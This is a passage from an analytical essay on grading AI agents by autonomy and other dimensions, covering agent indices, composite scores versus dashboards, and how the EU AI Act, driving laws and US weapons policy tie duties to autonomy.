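On these assumptions, a framework like ARC, with twelve dimensions and three levels, would order about one pair of agents in 65. Using fewer levels orders more pairs, but only by treating different agents as equal. Positive correlation between dimensions makes dominance more common, and negative correlation makes it rarer. If autonomy and efficacy are negatively correlated in real agents, even four dimensions may order few pairs.

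Allmendinger and colleagues also counted how many options in artificial optimisation problems were undominated by any other option. The share was under 5% with two objectives, about half with seven and over 99% with twenty. A safety team that reviewed every undominated agent would therefore review almost all of them if the profiles had enough dimensions.

### The AI Agent Index

A profile can be useful without ranking agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 agents as they were on December 31, 2025. It describes each agent in 45 fields, including tools, approval requirements and emergency stops, and gives no overall score.

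Browser agents had the highest autonomy, at levels 4 and 5 of a five-level scale. At level 5, the user only observes. Users had little chance to intervene once these agents started. Agents built on business platforms often ran at levels 3 to 5 after deployment, triggered by events such as a new email. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that could act autonomously had none. Nearly all the agents relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a fault in one family could affect many products at once. Separate risk scores for the 30 agents would not have revealed that shared weakness.

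The index also distinguishes between a safeguard that is confirmed to be absent and one for which the researchers found no public information. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one. A profile can leave a field blank, but anyone calculating a score would have to replace each blank with a number.

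Even without a score, Staufer and colleagues needed a yes-or-no rule to decide which of 95 candidates to include.

| Criteria | How many an agent must meet | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | All four | Does most tasks independently; can make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions; can choose tools and change things on a computer; adapts to new tasks |
| Impact | At least one | Substantial public interest, such as 10,000 searches; a developer worth at least $1 billion; a developer that belongs to a listed industry or transparency group or has signed certain safety commitments |
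| Practicality | All three | Publicly available; works with little setup; general purpose |

Because an agent has to meet all the agency criteria, one low level can exclude it, whereas under a gate one high level can be enough to include it. The grid controller fails on autonomy and generality, so it is excluded despite its 5 for efficacy. The game player is excluded because it does only one task. The coding agent meets the agency criteria but would be left out if it were available only inside one company.

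This rule suits an index of widely used, general-purpose agents, but in a safety law it would exempt an agent that can black out a city.

The criteria for including systems also affect what an index finds. The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), used different criteria and covered 67 systems in 33 fields. More than a quarter of the systems came from academic groups, and 36% of developers answered the researchers' questions, compared with 23% in the 2025 edition. Staufer and colleagues attribute the fall to their narrower criteria, because the academic groups in the earlier edition had responded at a high rate. A reader who compared only the two percentages could easily conclude that companies had become more secretive.

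### The Autonomous Agency Scale

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) keeps two separate averages for each system. It rates systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including memory over time, use of the environment and goal formation. Each system gets one set of ratings for when a user has given it a task (Active) and another for when it is idle (Ambient).

An agent that follows a schedule while idle gets a 2, and one that responds to outside events and adapts to context gets a 3. To get a 4, an agent must still do something after the assessor removes every prompt, schedule and outside event.

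| System | Active average | Ambient average |
|---|---|---|
| Airi | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Claude Code, which Presgraves assessed with the Claude Sonnet 4.6 model, works fairly independently on a task and does almost nothing between tasks. Combining its averages for these two states would give 1.43, which describes neither. Hermes and Manus have the same Active average, but Hermes also does scheduled work overnight. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent's permissions on overnight would need to know about this difference.

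Each of the two figures is still an average of ordinal levels. Claude Code's Ambient average of 0.57 comes from two 2s and five 0s, so it rounds to 1 although none of the ratings is 1. Its Active average is four times as high, but on the doubling scale used earlier, with 0 left as 0, the averages would be 3.14 and 0.57, a ratio of 5.5. The direction of the gap is more certain than its size, because none of the Ambient ratings is higher than the matching Active one. Presgraves acknowledges that nobody has shown the steps or the weights to be equal, and considers the individual ratings more meaningful than the averages.

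The individual ratings put the systems in a surprisingly clear order. Across all 14 ratings, one system dominates the other in 10 of the 15 pairs. With random ratings, this would happen in about 0.1% of pairs. Airi dominates the other five systems, Hermes dominates the remaining four, and Manus dominates Claude Code. Neither system dominates in the other five pairs.

Some systems may really be more self-directed in every respect. But one person, Presgraves, gave all the ratings, and an overall impression of a system could have raised or lowered all of its ratings. Presgraves also developed Airi, the companion system at the top. Airi's ratings come from about eleven months of use, and the others come mostly from public documentation. Airi's idle ratings also depend on Presgraves's judgement that its internal timer isn't a schedule. A rater who disagreed would lower its Ambient average to about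 2. Ratings from several independent people would show how much of the order is real.

### Indices and dashboards

Experts on national well-being have argued for decades about whether to publish one index or a dashboard of separate indicators. Sharpe (2004), in *Literature Review of Frameworks for Macro-indicators*, calls the two camps aggregators and non-aggregators. Aggregators believe that a single figure can capture something real and that it attracts media attention, and therefore policymakers' attention. Non-aggregators object mainly that the weights used to combine the indicators are arbitrary.

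Sharpe notes that many studies without an index still publish a scorecard of how many indicators are rising and how many are falling. This count is itself a crude composite, because it gives every indicator equal weight and ignores the size of each change.

In 2009, a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi made the best-known argument for a dashboard. It imagined a car with a meter that added the current speed to the remaining fuel, an analogy that the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives quotes in *Quality of life assessment is too important to be left to economists*. The total would be useless because drivers respond differently to high speed and low fuel. Adding up an AI system's autonomy and efficacy has the same problem, because an operator can't tell from the total whether to require approvals or remove permissions.

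However, the commission did recommend that statistical offices publish the information people need to build different indices, and it criticised large dashboards for mixing unlike indicators without showing which matter most. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives complains that the commission never explained why anyone should want a single measure of quality of life. The reason for a single measure is clearer for AI agents, because people must decide which agents to review first and whether a legal duty applies.

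The chairs of a later expert group, whose recommendations the OECD published, said that no single metric would ever be a good measure of a country's health. In May 2026, the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed a dashboard in *Counting What Counts*. The United Nations says the dashboard has 31 indicators. Governments have since discussed adding a headline number. The United Nations reports that some participants want no headline number, others want a few, and others want a single composite index.

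### Formulas against unaided judgement

Readers can still make their own composite score when a report leaves one out. Fleurbaey (2026) argues in *On dashboards and indicators* that anyone who uses a dashboard to make consistent decisions is implicitly ranking combinations of its indicators, and that a numerical formula could represent that ranking. A reviewer who always examines agents like the grid controller before agents like the game player has effectively chosen a relative weight for efficacy and autonomy. Nobody else can inspect that weighting, and the reviewer may not apply it consistently.

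Research on prediction makes this a serious objection. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as who would relapse or who would succeed in training. The formulas did at least as well in almost all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

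Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that the exact weights in a formula often matter little. Formulas with equal weights, and even some with random weights of the correct sign, could predict outcomes better than experts. People are often good at choosing which facts matter but combine them inconsistently, while a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts.

This research supports choosing a rule in advance, but the rule doesn't have to be an average. Gates and lookup tables also give the same result for the same profile. An organisation can therefore publish profiles without a composite score and still classify agents by a fixed rule.

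The case for an average is weaker for agents than for Dawes's examples. Researchers could compare predicted grades or diagnoses with the actual ones, but they don't yet have comparable records of harm by agents. Equal weights also work best when the predictors tend to rise together, because most sensible weights then give similar rankings. The example agents' rankings depend heavily on the weights because efficacy doesn't rise with the other dimensions. A formula can't correct inconsistent ratings either, so CVSS users who rated the same flaws twice often put them in different severity bands.

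Meehl also described a case where people should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but he has just broken his leg. The formula leaves out the decisive fact. An agent's control of a power grid could be equally decisive, even if its average score is low. The danger is that people treat too many facts as decisive and overrule the formula too often. An organisation can limit this by using gates, which list the decisive facts in advance.

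Fleurbaey's argument also matters less when nobody has to choose between agents. An organisation can narrow the grid controller's permissions and monitor the game player more closely without deciding which is more dangerous. But a team that has time to review only one of them has to choose.

An experiment could test which format works best. Researchers would give reviewers descriptions of past deployments, some of which had caused harm, and ask them to pick the ones to examine first. One group would see only profiles, another only scores and a third both. The best format would be the one that helped reviewers find the largest number of harmful deployments in a fixed number of reviews.

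### Publishing a tier with its profile

Fleurbaey recommends publishing an index and its dashboard together, because a change in an index is of little use to anyone who can't see what caused it. He also wants several indices, since people disagree about what makes a good society. Similarly, an insurer using an agency profile may want expected losses, while a security team wants the worst case, so each could have its own result based on the same profile.

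A risk tier published with the agent's profile would work better than a decimal score for most safety decisions. The publisher should also name the levels that decided the tier. The table lists those levels for the gate described earlier, which covers agents with efficacy of at least 4, or autonomy of at least 4 with efficacy of at least 3.

| Agent | Tier | Deciding levels | Smallest change that would alter the tier |
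|---|---|---|---|
| Grid controller | Strict | Efficacy 5 | Efficacy falls by two levels |
| Coding agent | Strict | Autonomy 4 with efficacy 3 | Either falls by one level |
| Research assistant | Standard | Neither condition met | Efficacy rises by two levels, or autonomy and efficacy rise by one each |
| Game player | Standard | Neither condition met | Efficacy rises by two levels |

Operators can act on the last column. Requiring more approvals could move the coding agent to the standard tier, but it would not change the tier of the grid controller, whose operator would have to reduce what it controls.

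Readers may still ignore everything except the tier. Publishers of CVSS scores usually include a short code that records the answers behind the score, yet many people use only the score. Putting the reason in the tier's name, as in "strict: efficacy", would make the reason harder to overlook.

Some levels should be ranges, because one product can work in several ways. Staufer and colleagues rated ChatGPT Agent from 2 to 4 for autonomy on their five-level scale, and found that a single product could range from level 1 in ordinary chat to between 3 and 5 on long research tasks. Suppose the coding agent also has a mode with an autonomy level of only 2. Its mean then ranges from 3.0 to 3.5. It meets the gate only in its more autonomous mode, and in the less autonomous mode it no longer dominates the research assistant. The published profile should give the whole range, and the tier should depend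 on the highest level that users can switch on.

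## What "varying levels of autonomy" does in law

A company can publish an agent's profile without ranking the agent, but a law has to specify which systems its duties cover. No duty in the European Union's AI Act begins at a stated level of autonomy, although the Act's first definition refers to levels of autonomy.

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system must also infer from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. It may adapt after deployment, but the definition doesn't require it.

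### A minimum level of autonomy

Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, explains the phrase to mean that AI systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention. In its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission treats autonomy as a necessary condition for being an AI system. Any system with a reasonable degree of independence meets this condition, which excludes only systems designed to work solely under full manual control.

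This minimum is very low. A system that needs a person to type in every input still meets it if the system produces a result that nobody specified exactly, so a chatbot that waits for each prompt is autonomous enough. All four example agents also meet it, including the grid controller at level 2 and the game player at level 5.

The autonomy condition also overlaps with the requirement that a system infers its outputs. The Commission considers inference key to making a system autonomous, so almost any system that infers will also be autonomous enough. The inference requirement excludes more software than the autonomy condition does. For example, the Commission says a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions with fixed rules may fall outside the definition. The chatbot is an AI system in law, but this chess program may not be, even though it can choose every move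 by itself.

The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and wants each system assessed on its own characteristics. It also declines to give a complete list of the systems the definition covers or excludes. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The law firm Linklaters complains that this leaves unclear where ordinary software becomes AI, although AlphaFold clearly qualifies and the old arcade game Frogger clearly doesn't. Linklaters finds the guidance on autonomy especially hard to follow, because most programs run without human involvement once written. It would have preferred a more practical approach, such as presuming for now that only certain techniques, like machine learning, count as AI.

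Linklaters also doubts that the problem matters much in practice, because the Act's main duties apply to a few kinds of use, and the technology behind those uses will often clearly be AI. This is mostly convincing, but credit scoring may be an exception. Lenders have long used simple regression models, the Commission places some uses of regression outside the definition, and assessing people's creditworthiness is one of the Act's high-risk uses. Whether a lender using such a model has to meet the high-risk duties could therefore depend on the definition.

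### What sorts systems instead

The Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. It prohibits some practices, such as harmful manipulation. It sets many requirements for high-risk systems and transparency duties for a few other kinds. The Commission expects the Act to impose no duties for the vast majority of AI systems.

The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain two ways a system can be high-risk. The first concerns products covered by specific EU safety laws, such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. The second concerns uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy.

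Under both routes, classification depends heavily on the system's intended purpose, as its provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under the Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system, such as a general-purpose agent, as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of its intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service wouldn't help a provider whose advertising promotes it. The Commission published the draft on May 19, 2026, and took comments until July 23.

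As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the draft treats human involvement as irrelevant to classification because it can't change a system's purpose or the area in which people use it. A provider therefore can't avoid high-risk status by adding a human approval step. Human oversight is one of the requirements that a high-risk system has to meet.

The example agents show how little autonomy affects the outcome.

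| Agent | Autonomy | Likely classification | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid controller | 2 | High-risk if it is a safety component of the electricity supply | Whether its purpose is to protect people or the grid |
| Research assistant | 3 | High-risk if its provider intends it to help judges research the law | Who will use it, and for what |
| Coding agent | 4 | Not high-risk as an ordinary programming tool | No listed use |
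| Game player | 5 | Not high-risk | No listed use |

The two agents with the highest autonomy are the least likely to be classified as high-risk. That is the right result for the game player, which a highest-level rule would wrongly flag. The coding agent is a harder case because it could seriously damage a company's systems even though none of its ordinary work is on the list of high-risk uses.

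Efficacy doesn't determine the classification either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and narrowed what counts as a safety component. According to one of its recitals, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Improving performance or automating a process isn't enough. A grid controller built to prevent dangerous overloads would therefore probably be high-risk, while one built only to route power more cheaply might not be, even though either could black out a city and both would have an efficacy of 5.

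Something close to autonomy matters in one exception to the list. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. A tool that puts job applications into a common format might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants wouldn't, even if a recruiter made every final decision. The exception depends on how much the system's task shapes the decision, whether or not a person checks the result. It never applies to systems that profile people.

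### Where the degree of autonomy counts

The Act treats autonomy as a matter of degree in two other places. The first is Article 7, which lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list if they are at least as risky as those already there. The Commission must consider eleven criteria, and the fourth is how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it. Others include how severe and how reversible the possible harm is, and whether the people affected can opt out.

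The Commission judges the profile as a whole. The article gives no weights and no minimum for any criterion, so the Commission could add a use in which systems have little autonomy if the harm would be severe and hard to reverse. This flexibility avoids the problems of averaging but makes the decision hard to predict.

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the list only if they fall within the eight existing areas. If ordinary programming falls within none of them, the Commission can't add the coding agent, however autonomous it becomes. The European Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add it.

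The second place is Article 14(3), which requires human oversight measures for high-risk systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to, among other things, understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. A provider of a highly autonomous system should therefore do more to make oversight possible, but the article doesn't specify how much more or how to measure autonomy.

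Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale wouldn't fit this article well, because it defines autonomy partly by how much the principal oversees the agent. Adding an approval step would lower the agent's level and therefore the oversight the law required, which could justify removing the step. The article makes more sense if autonomy means what a system could do if nobody intervened. The Commission suggests this reading when it refers to systems with the capability to operate with little or no human intervention. ExxonMobil similarly rates what an agent can do on a separate scale from what it is allowed to do.

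Neither article applies yet. The definition of an AI system has applied since February 2, 2025, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Until then, a system's degree of autonomy has little legal effect under the Act, except as one of the criteria for designating the most powerful general-purpose models.

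### The Commission's position on AI agents

The Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission argues that the Act doesn't need one, because its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover agents. An agent with a high-risk use will be subject to the same requirements as any other high-risk system. The Commission calls its views preliminary and says it will consider new strategies if agents turn out to need them.

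*AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen took a similar position in April 2026. MLex, a legal news service, reported that the Commission's initial views then raised the question of whether agents always qualify as AI systems. The guidelines set such a low minimum that it is hard to see how an agent built on a language model could fail to qualify.

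The Digital Omnibus mentions agentic AI once, in a list of codes that organisations assessing high-risk systems use to specify which technologies they are competent to assess. Agentic AI shares the last code with other "emerging AI technologies". The code adds no duties for agents, but it suggests that lawmakers expected assessors to need different skills for them.

Some of the Commission's advisers want autonomy to matter more. *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a statement of November 16, 2026, by its chief scientific advisers and its ethics group, recommends stronger testing and oversight for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Read literally, the "or" means that high autonomy would be enough by itself, so the recommendation would cover even the harmless game player.

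Dedicated rules for agents are rare elsewhere too. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found only one formal framework for agentic AI, which Singapore released in January 2026.

### How a description became a condition

The phrase comes from the definition of an AI system in the OECD's 2019 AI principles. After describing what such a system does, the OECD added a second sentence noting that AI systems have varying levels of autonomy. This sentence clarified that the definition covered everything from simple tools to independent machines.

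The definition in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act relied on a list of programming techniques and didn't mention autonomy. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed a definition closer to the OECD's and moved the words about autonomy into the main sentence. This turned an observation about AI systems as a group into a condition that each system has to meet. This explains the odd wording, since a single system doesn't normally have varying levels of autonomy unless it has several modes.

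Other lawmakers have borrowed the OECD's wording in different ways.

| Text | Wording on autonomy | Role |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Describes AI systems in general |
| OECD principles, revised 2023 | Different systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" | Describes AI systems in general |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Almost the same as the OECD's 2023 wording | Describes AI systems in general |
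| EU AI Act, 2024 | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Condition for each system |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | "varies in its level of autonomy" | Condition for each model |

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy calls for governments to adjust their safeguards to the severity and probability of harm, and doesn't attach any duty to autonomy. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, used most of the OECD's definition but left out the words about autonomy. The omission probably changed very little, because those words exclude few systems.

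SB 53 is California's safety law for the most advanced AI models. Read literally, its definition of an AI model would exclude one whose autonomy never changed, though a court is unlikely to read it that way. Computing power and company revenue determine which developers have the main duties, but SB 53 also uses autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk. One danger it covers is a model carrying out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it. The harm from a single incident must also exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Autonomy matters here only in combination with a particular act and its consequences, much like the gates described earlier.

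### Grades of automated driving

Road-traffic laws do attach duties to grades of autonomy. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow cars that drive themselves while a driver stays ready to take over, and again in 2021 to allow cars with no driver. The Act has its own names for these grades, but they roughly match levels 3 and 4 of the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted for their autonomy levels.

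| Grade | What people have to do | Limit on the owner's strict liability for deaths and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving, including driver assistance | The driver drives and watches the road | €5 million per accident |
| Highly or fully automated | The driver may look away, but must stay alert enough to take over when the car asks or when a problem is obvious | €10 million |
| Autonomous | Nobody drives; a technical supervisor can switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre | €10 million |

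Each step changes who has to pay attention. At the highest grade, an autonomous car may also operate only in areas that the authorities have approved.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a self-driving test instead of numbered levels. A vehicle passes if its designers intended one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment is in control and nobody is watching the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that steers, brakes and changes lanes well on its own still fails the test if someone has to watch the road.

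The UK test turns a scale of autonomy into a yes-or-no question and adds a requirement about how well the vehicle drives. The government must write safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Once a vehicle is authorised, a company is responsible for how it drives. A person sitting in the car ready to take over can't normally be prosecuted for how it drives itself, but must still respond to the car's requests to do so.

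The quality requirement corrects a weakness in the engineers' levels. The levels describe only how a car and a person divide the work of driving, so a car that drives itself badly can have the same level as one that drives itself well. Manufacturers can also influence the level through what they tell the driver to do.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department grades weapons by autonomy in Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

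The grade helps determine who has to approve the weapon. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them, but semi-autonomous weapons don't. The directive also exempts some autonomous weapons that operators supervise, such as those that defend a crewed ship by shooting down incoming missiles too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. This exemption covers attacks on objects, not on people. Whether a weapon needs this approval therefore depends on its target and purpose as well as its autonomy.

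Even this classification depends on how people use a weapon. A missile that searches for a target after launch can count as semi-autonomous if the military's tactics make it likely that the only targets within its search area are the ones an operator chose. A missile with identical software might not qualify if the tactics gave no such assurance.

The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't specify those levels. The Defense Department therefore has a fairly clear rule for which weapons need senior review, and relies more on judgement to decide what a weapon's design should allow.

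### Why grading suits a fixed task

Driving laws can rely on autonomy because the other dimensions of a car's profile (goal complexity, efficacy and generality) hardly change. A car with driver assistance and a car with no driver do the same task on the same roads, and a crash in either can do about the same damage. A higher autonomy grade therefore mostly means that a person does less, and lawmakers largely avoid the aggregation problem of deciding how much autonomy offsets how much efficacy.

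A fixed task also gives regulators a standard of comparison. They can ask whether a car is safer than a competent human driver, and they can count crashes per mile. They can decide in advance what a person must do at each grade, because the possible emergencies are broadly similar across cars.

Office agents share almost none of these features. An autonomy level of 4 could describe a coding agent that changes a test server or one that changes a hospital's live systems. If a general law imposed duties starting at level 4, it would cover the coding agent and the game player but exempt the grid controller. Lowering the threshold to 2 would cover the grid controller, but also the research assistant and nearly every other useful agent.

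A regulator could still use grades for a single kind of work. For payments, for example, a bank agent might prepare transfers for approval, make small transfers alone and report them, or make transfers of any size. The task and the possible loss are specific enough that each grade could have its own duties. The regulator would need another set of grades for prescribing medicine, and neither set could be used to compare a payments agent with a prescribing agent.

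### Rules and standards

A bright-line rule is a legal requirement that is triggered by a stated fact or number and takes little judgement to apply, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. A legal standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves more for officials and courts to decide in each case. Legal standards are different from technical standards, which are documents that engineers follow.

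Supporters of legal standards can point to how quickly AI changes. A list of techniques or a table of autonomy levels could be outdated before a legislature finishes debating it, while a duty to provide suitable oversight can apply to systems not yet invented. Standards also let officials consider facts that a rule leaves out, such as an engineer approving every request without reading it. A firm also can't satisfy a standard just by designing its product to fall slightly below a numerical threshold.

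Those who prefer rules reply that a standard postpones the difficult decisions and passes the cost of making them to everyone who has to comply. Small firms may not be able to afford the lawyers, and regulators in different countries may reach different answers about the same product. Montana's speed limits show the risk of relying on a standard. In the 1990s, the state required daytime drivers to keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed. Its supreme court struck down that limit in 1998 as too vague for drivers to know what was illegal, and the legislature returned to a numerical limit.

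The AI Act has had a similar difficulty. Technical standards should turn its general requirements into specific steps, and a high-risk system that follows them is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then they had published only one standard, on quality management. The Digital Omnibus gives this delay as one reason that compliance had become harder than expected. Open wording let lawmakers agree on the Act, but it also helped delay the Act's high-risk duties.

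Checking compliance with a standard can also be expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods for Article 14 that range from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist is enough to confirm that a system has a stop button, but finding out whether people press it in time takes an experiment. If regulators can afford only the checklist, the standard becomes a rule in practice, and perhaps a poor one.

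Defenders of standards can answer that a rule is cheap to apply only because it ignores relevant facts. It will cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones, and these mistakes can cost more than the legal advice a standard requires. They can also argue that uncertainty at the edges is normal in law. As Linklaters observes, no one has ever fixed the boundary between an idea and its protected expression, yet copyright law still works.

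The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules are the better choice for situations that arise often and resemble one another. Suppose a detailed autonomy rule costs €5 million more to write than a standard, but a firm spends €2,000 applying it to each deployment instead of €20,000. The rule then saves €18,000 per deployment, and the savings exceed the extra drafting cost after 278 deployments.

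Mistakes can reverse this result. Suppose the rule misclassifies 10% of deployments, the standard misclassifies 5%, and each mistake costs €200,000 on average. The rule's extra mistakes then cost an average of €10,000 per deployment, so it needs 625 deployments to pay for itself. If the average mistake costs more than €360,000, the rule never pays for itself.

These figures are invented, but they show what the choice depends on. Agents are numerous, which favours rules, but they also vary widely, so a rule based on autonomy alone misclassifies more of them. Limiting the rule to one task reduces these mistakes. Article 14 already contains such a rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, unless the system is used for policing, migration, border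 control or asylum and the law treats that requirement as disproportionate.

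## Legal designation by several criteria

Some regulators combine a rule with a standard, using a numerical threshold to settle most cases and officials' judgement for the rest. Often, meeting the threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that holds unless the firm proves otherwise. The European Union uses one such presumption for the most powerful AI models and another for the largest online platforms. Bank regulators instead calculate a score from several measurements, and a US financial council considers a list of factors without a formula.

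### AI models with systemic risk

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as the language models inside most agents, separately from AI systems. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have extra duties, including assessing and reducing those risks and reporting serious incidents. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's current text, a model can get this status in two ways. First, it qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Second, the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

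The Commission must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII when making that decision. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the text.

| Criterion | Related agency dimensions |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | None |
| Quality or size of the training data | None |
| Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | None |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Generality, loosely |
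| Test results, including range of tasks, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Autonomy, efficacy, generality |
| Reach, presumed to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | None |
| Number of registered end users | None |

Autonomy is one item within one of the seven criteria, and the annex gives no weights. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment", but the Commission also states, in its answers to common questions about the Act, that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". These statements can both be true because an unweighted list lets officials base a decision on any item. A developer therefore can't easily predict which item they will choose.

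Autonomy and access to tools are also awkward criteria for a model, since both depend on the deployment. If the research assistant and the coding agent run on the same model, the Commission has to decide whether to judge that model by the tools it could use or by the ones it usually gets. Customers who give an agent more power don't take on the model provider's duties. In its July 2025 guidelines (published in full by PPC Land, 2025), the Commission treats another company as the provider of a modified model only if that company has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, and giving an agent permission to operate power switches uses none.

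These rules apply only if the model is also general-purpose. Under the guidelines, for example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to play chess or video games is not general-purpose, and neither is one that only simulates physical systems. The game player's model would therefore be outside these rules, and so would the grid controller's if it only managed electricity. Low generality would then exempt the grid controller despite its score of 5 for efficacy, although the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems may still cover it.

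The designation power matters most for models below the compute threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold. Annex XIII names biological sequences as an example of inputs and outputs, and the paper infers from this that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. But the Commission would first have to accept that a protein model is general-purpose, and its guidelines exclude models that do only a narrow set of tasks well.

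It is less clear whether popularity alone could be enough for designation. Recital 111 presents advanced capabilities and a large market impact through reach as alternatives. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) studies the reach criterion for the Commission's research centre. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues for a stricter reading, under which a model must have high-impact capabilities and also pose a "systemic risk" as the Act defines it. That definition covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so a mediocre model with 10,000 business customers would not qualify. The stricter reading fits the definition better, but it gives the reach criterion little effect.

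### How a provider contests the status

The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total computation before the main training run begins, since they plan their computing needs in advance.

The provider can argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It must support this with evidence, such as actual or forecast test results showing that the model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission considers whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, taking into account how far the model is above the threshold. Before rejecting the arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. It gives reasons for its decision either way. The extra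 duties apply during the review, so a weak case doesn't delay them. If the Commission accepts the arguments, these duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

Safeguards are not grounds for exemption. In the Commission's view, a model with good filters still poses the risk that the filters are meant to reduce. If safeguards were grounds for exemption, a provider could use them to escape the duty to maintain them.

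The presumption should become easier to rebut as the "most advanced" models improve, unless the European Commission raises the fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If the leading models used 10²⁷ operations, a model that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ would have had about an eightieth of their training compute and would probably be well behind them. The Commission can change the number, and it has mentioned adding further thresholds as another option. The Act's text as of July 27, 2026 still had the original figure.

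A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

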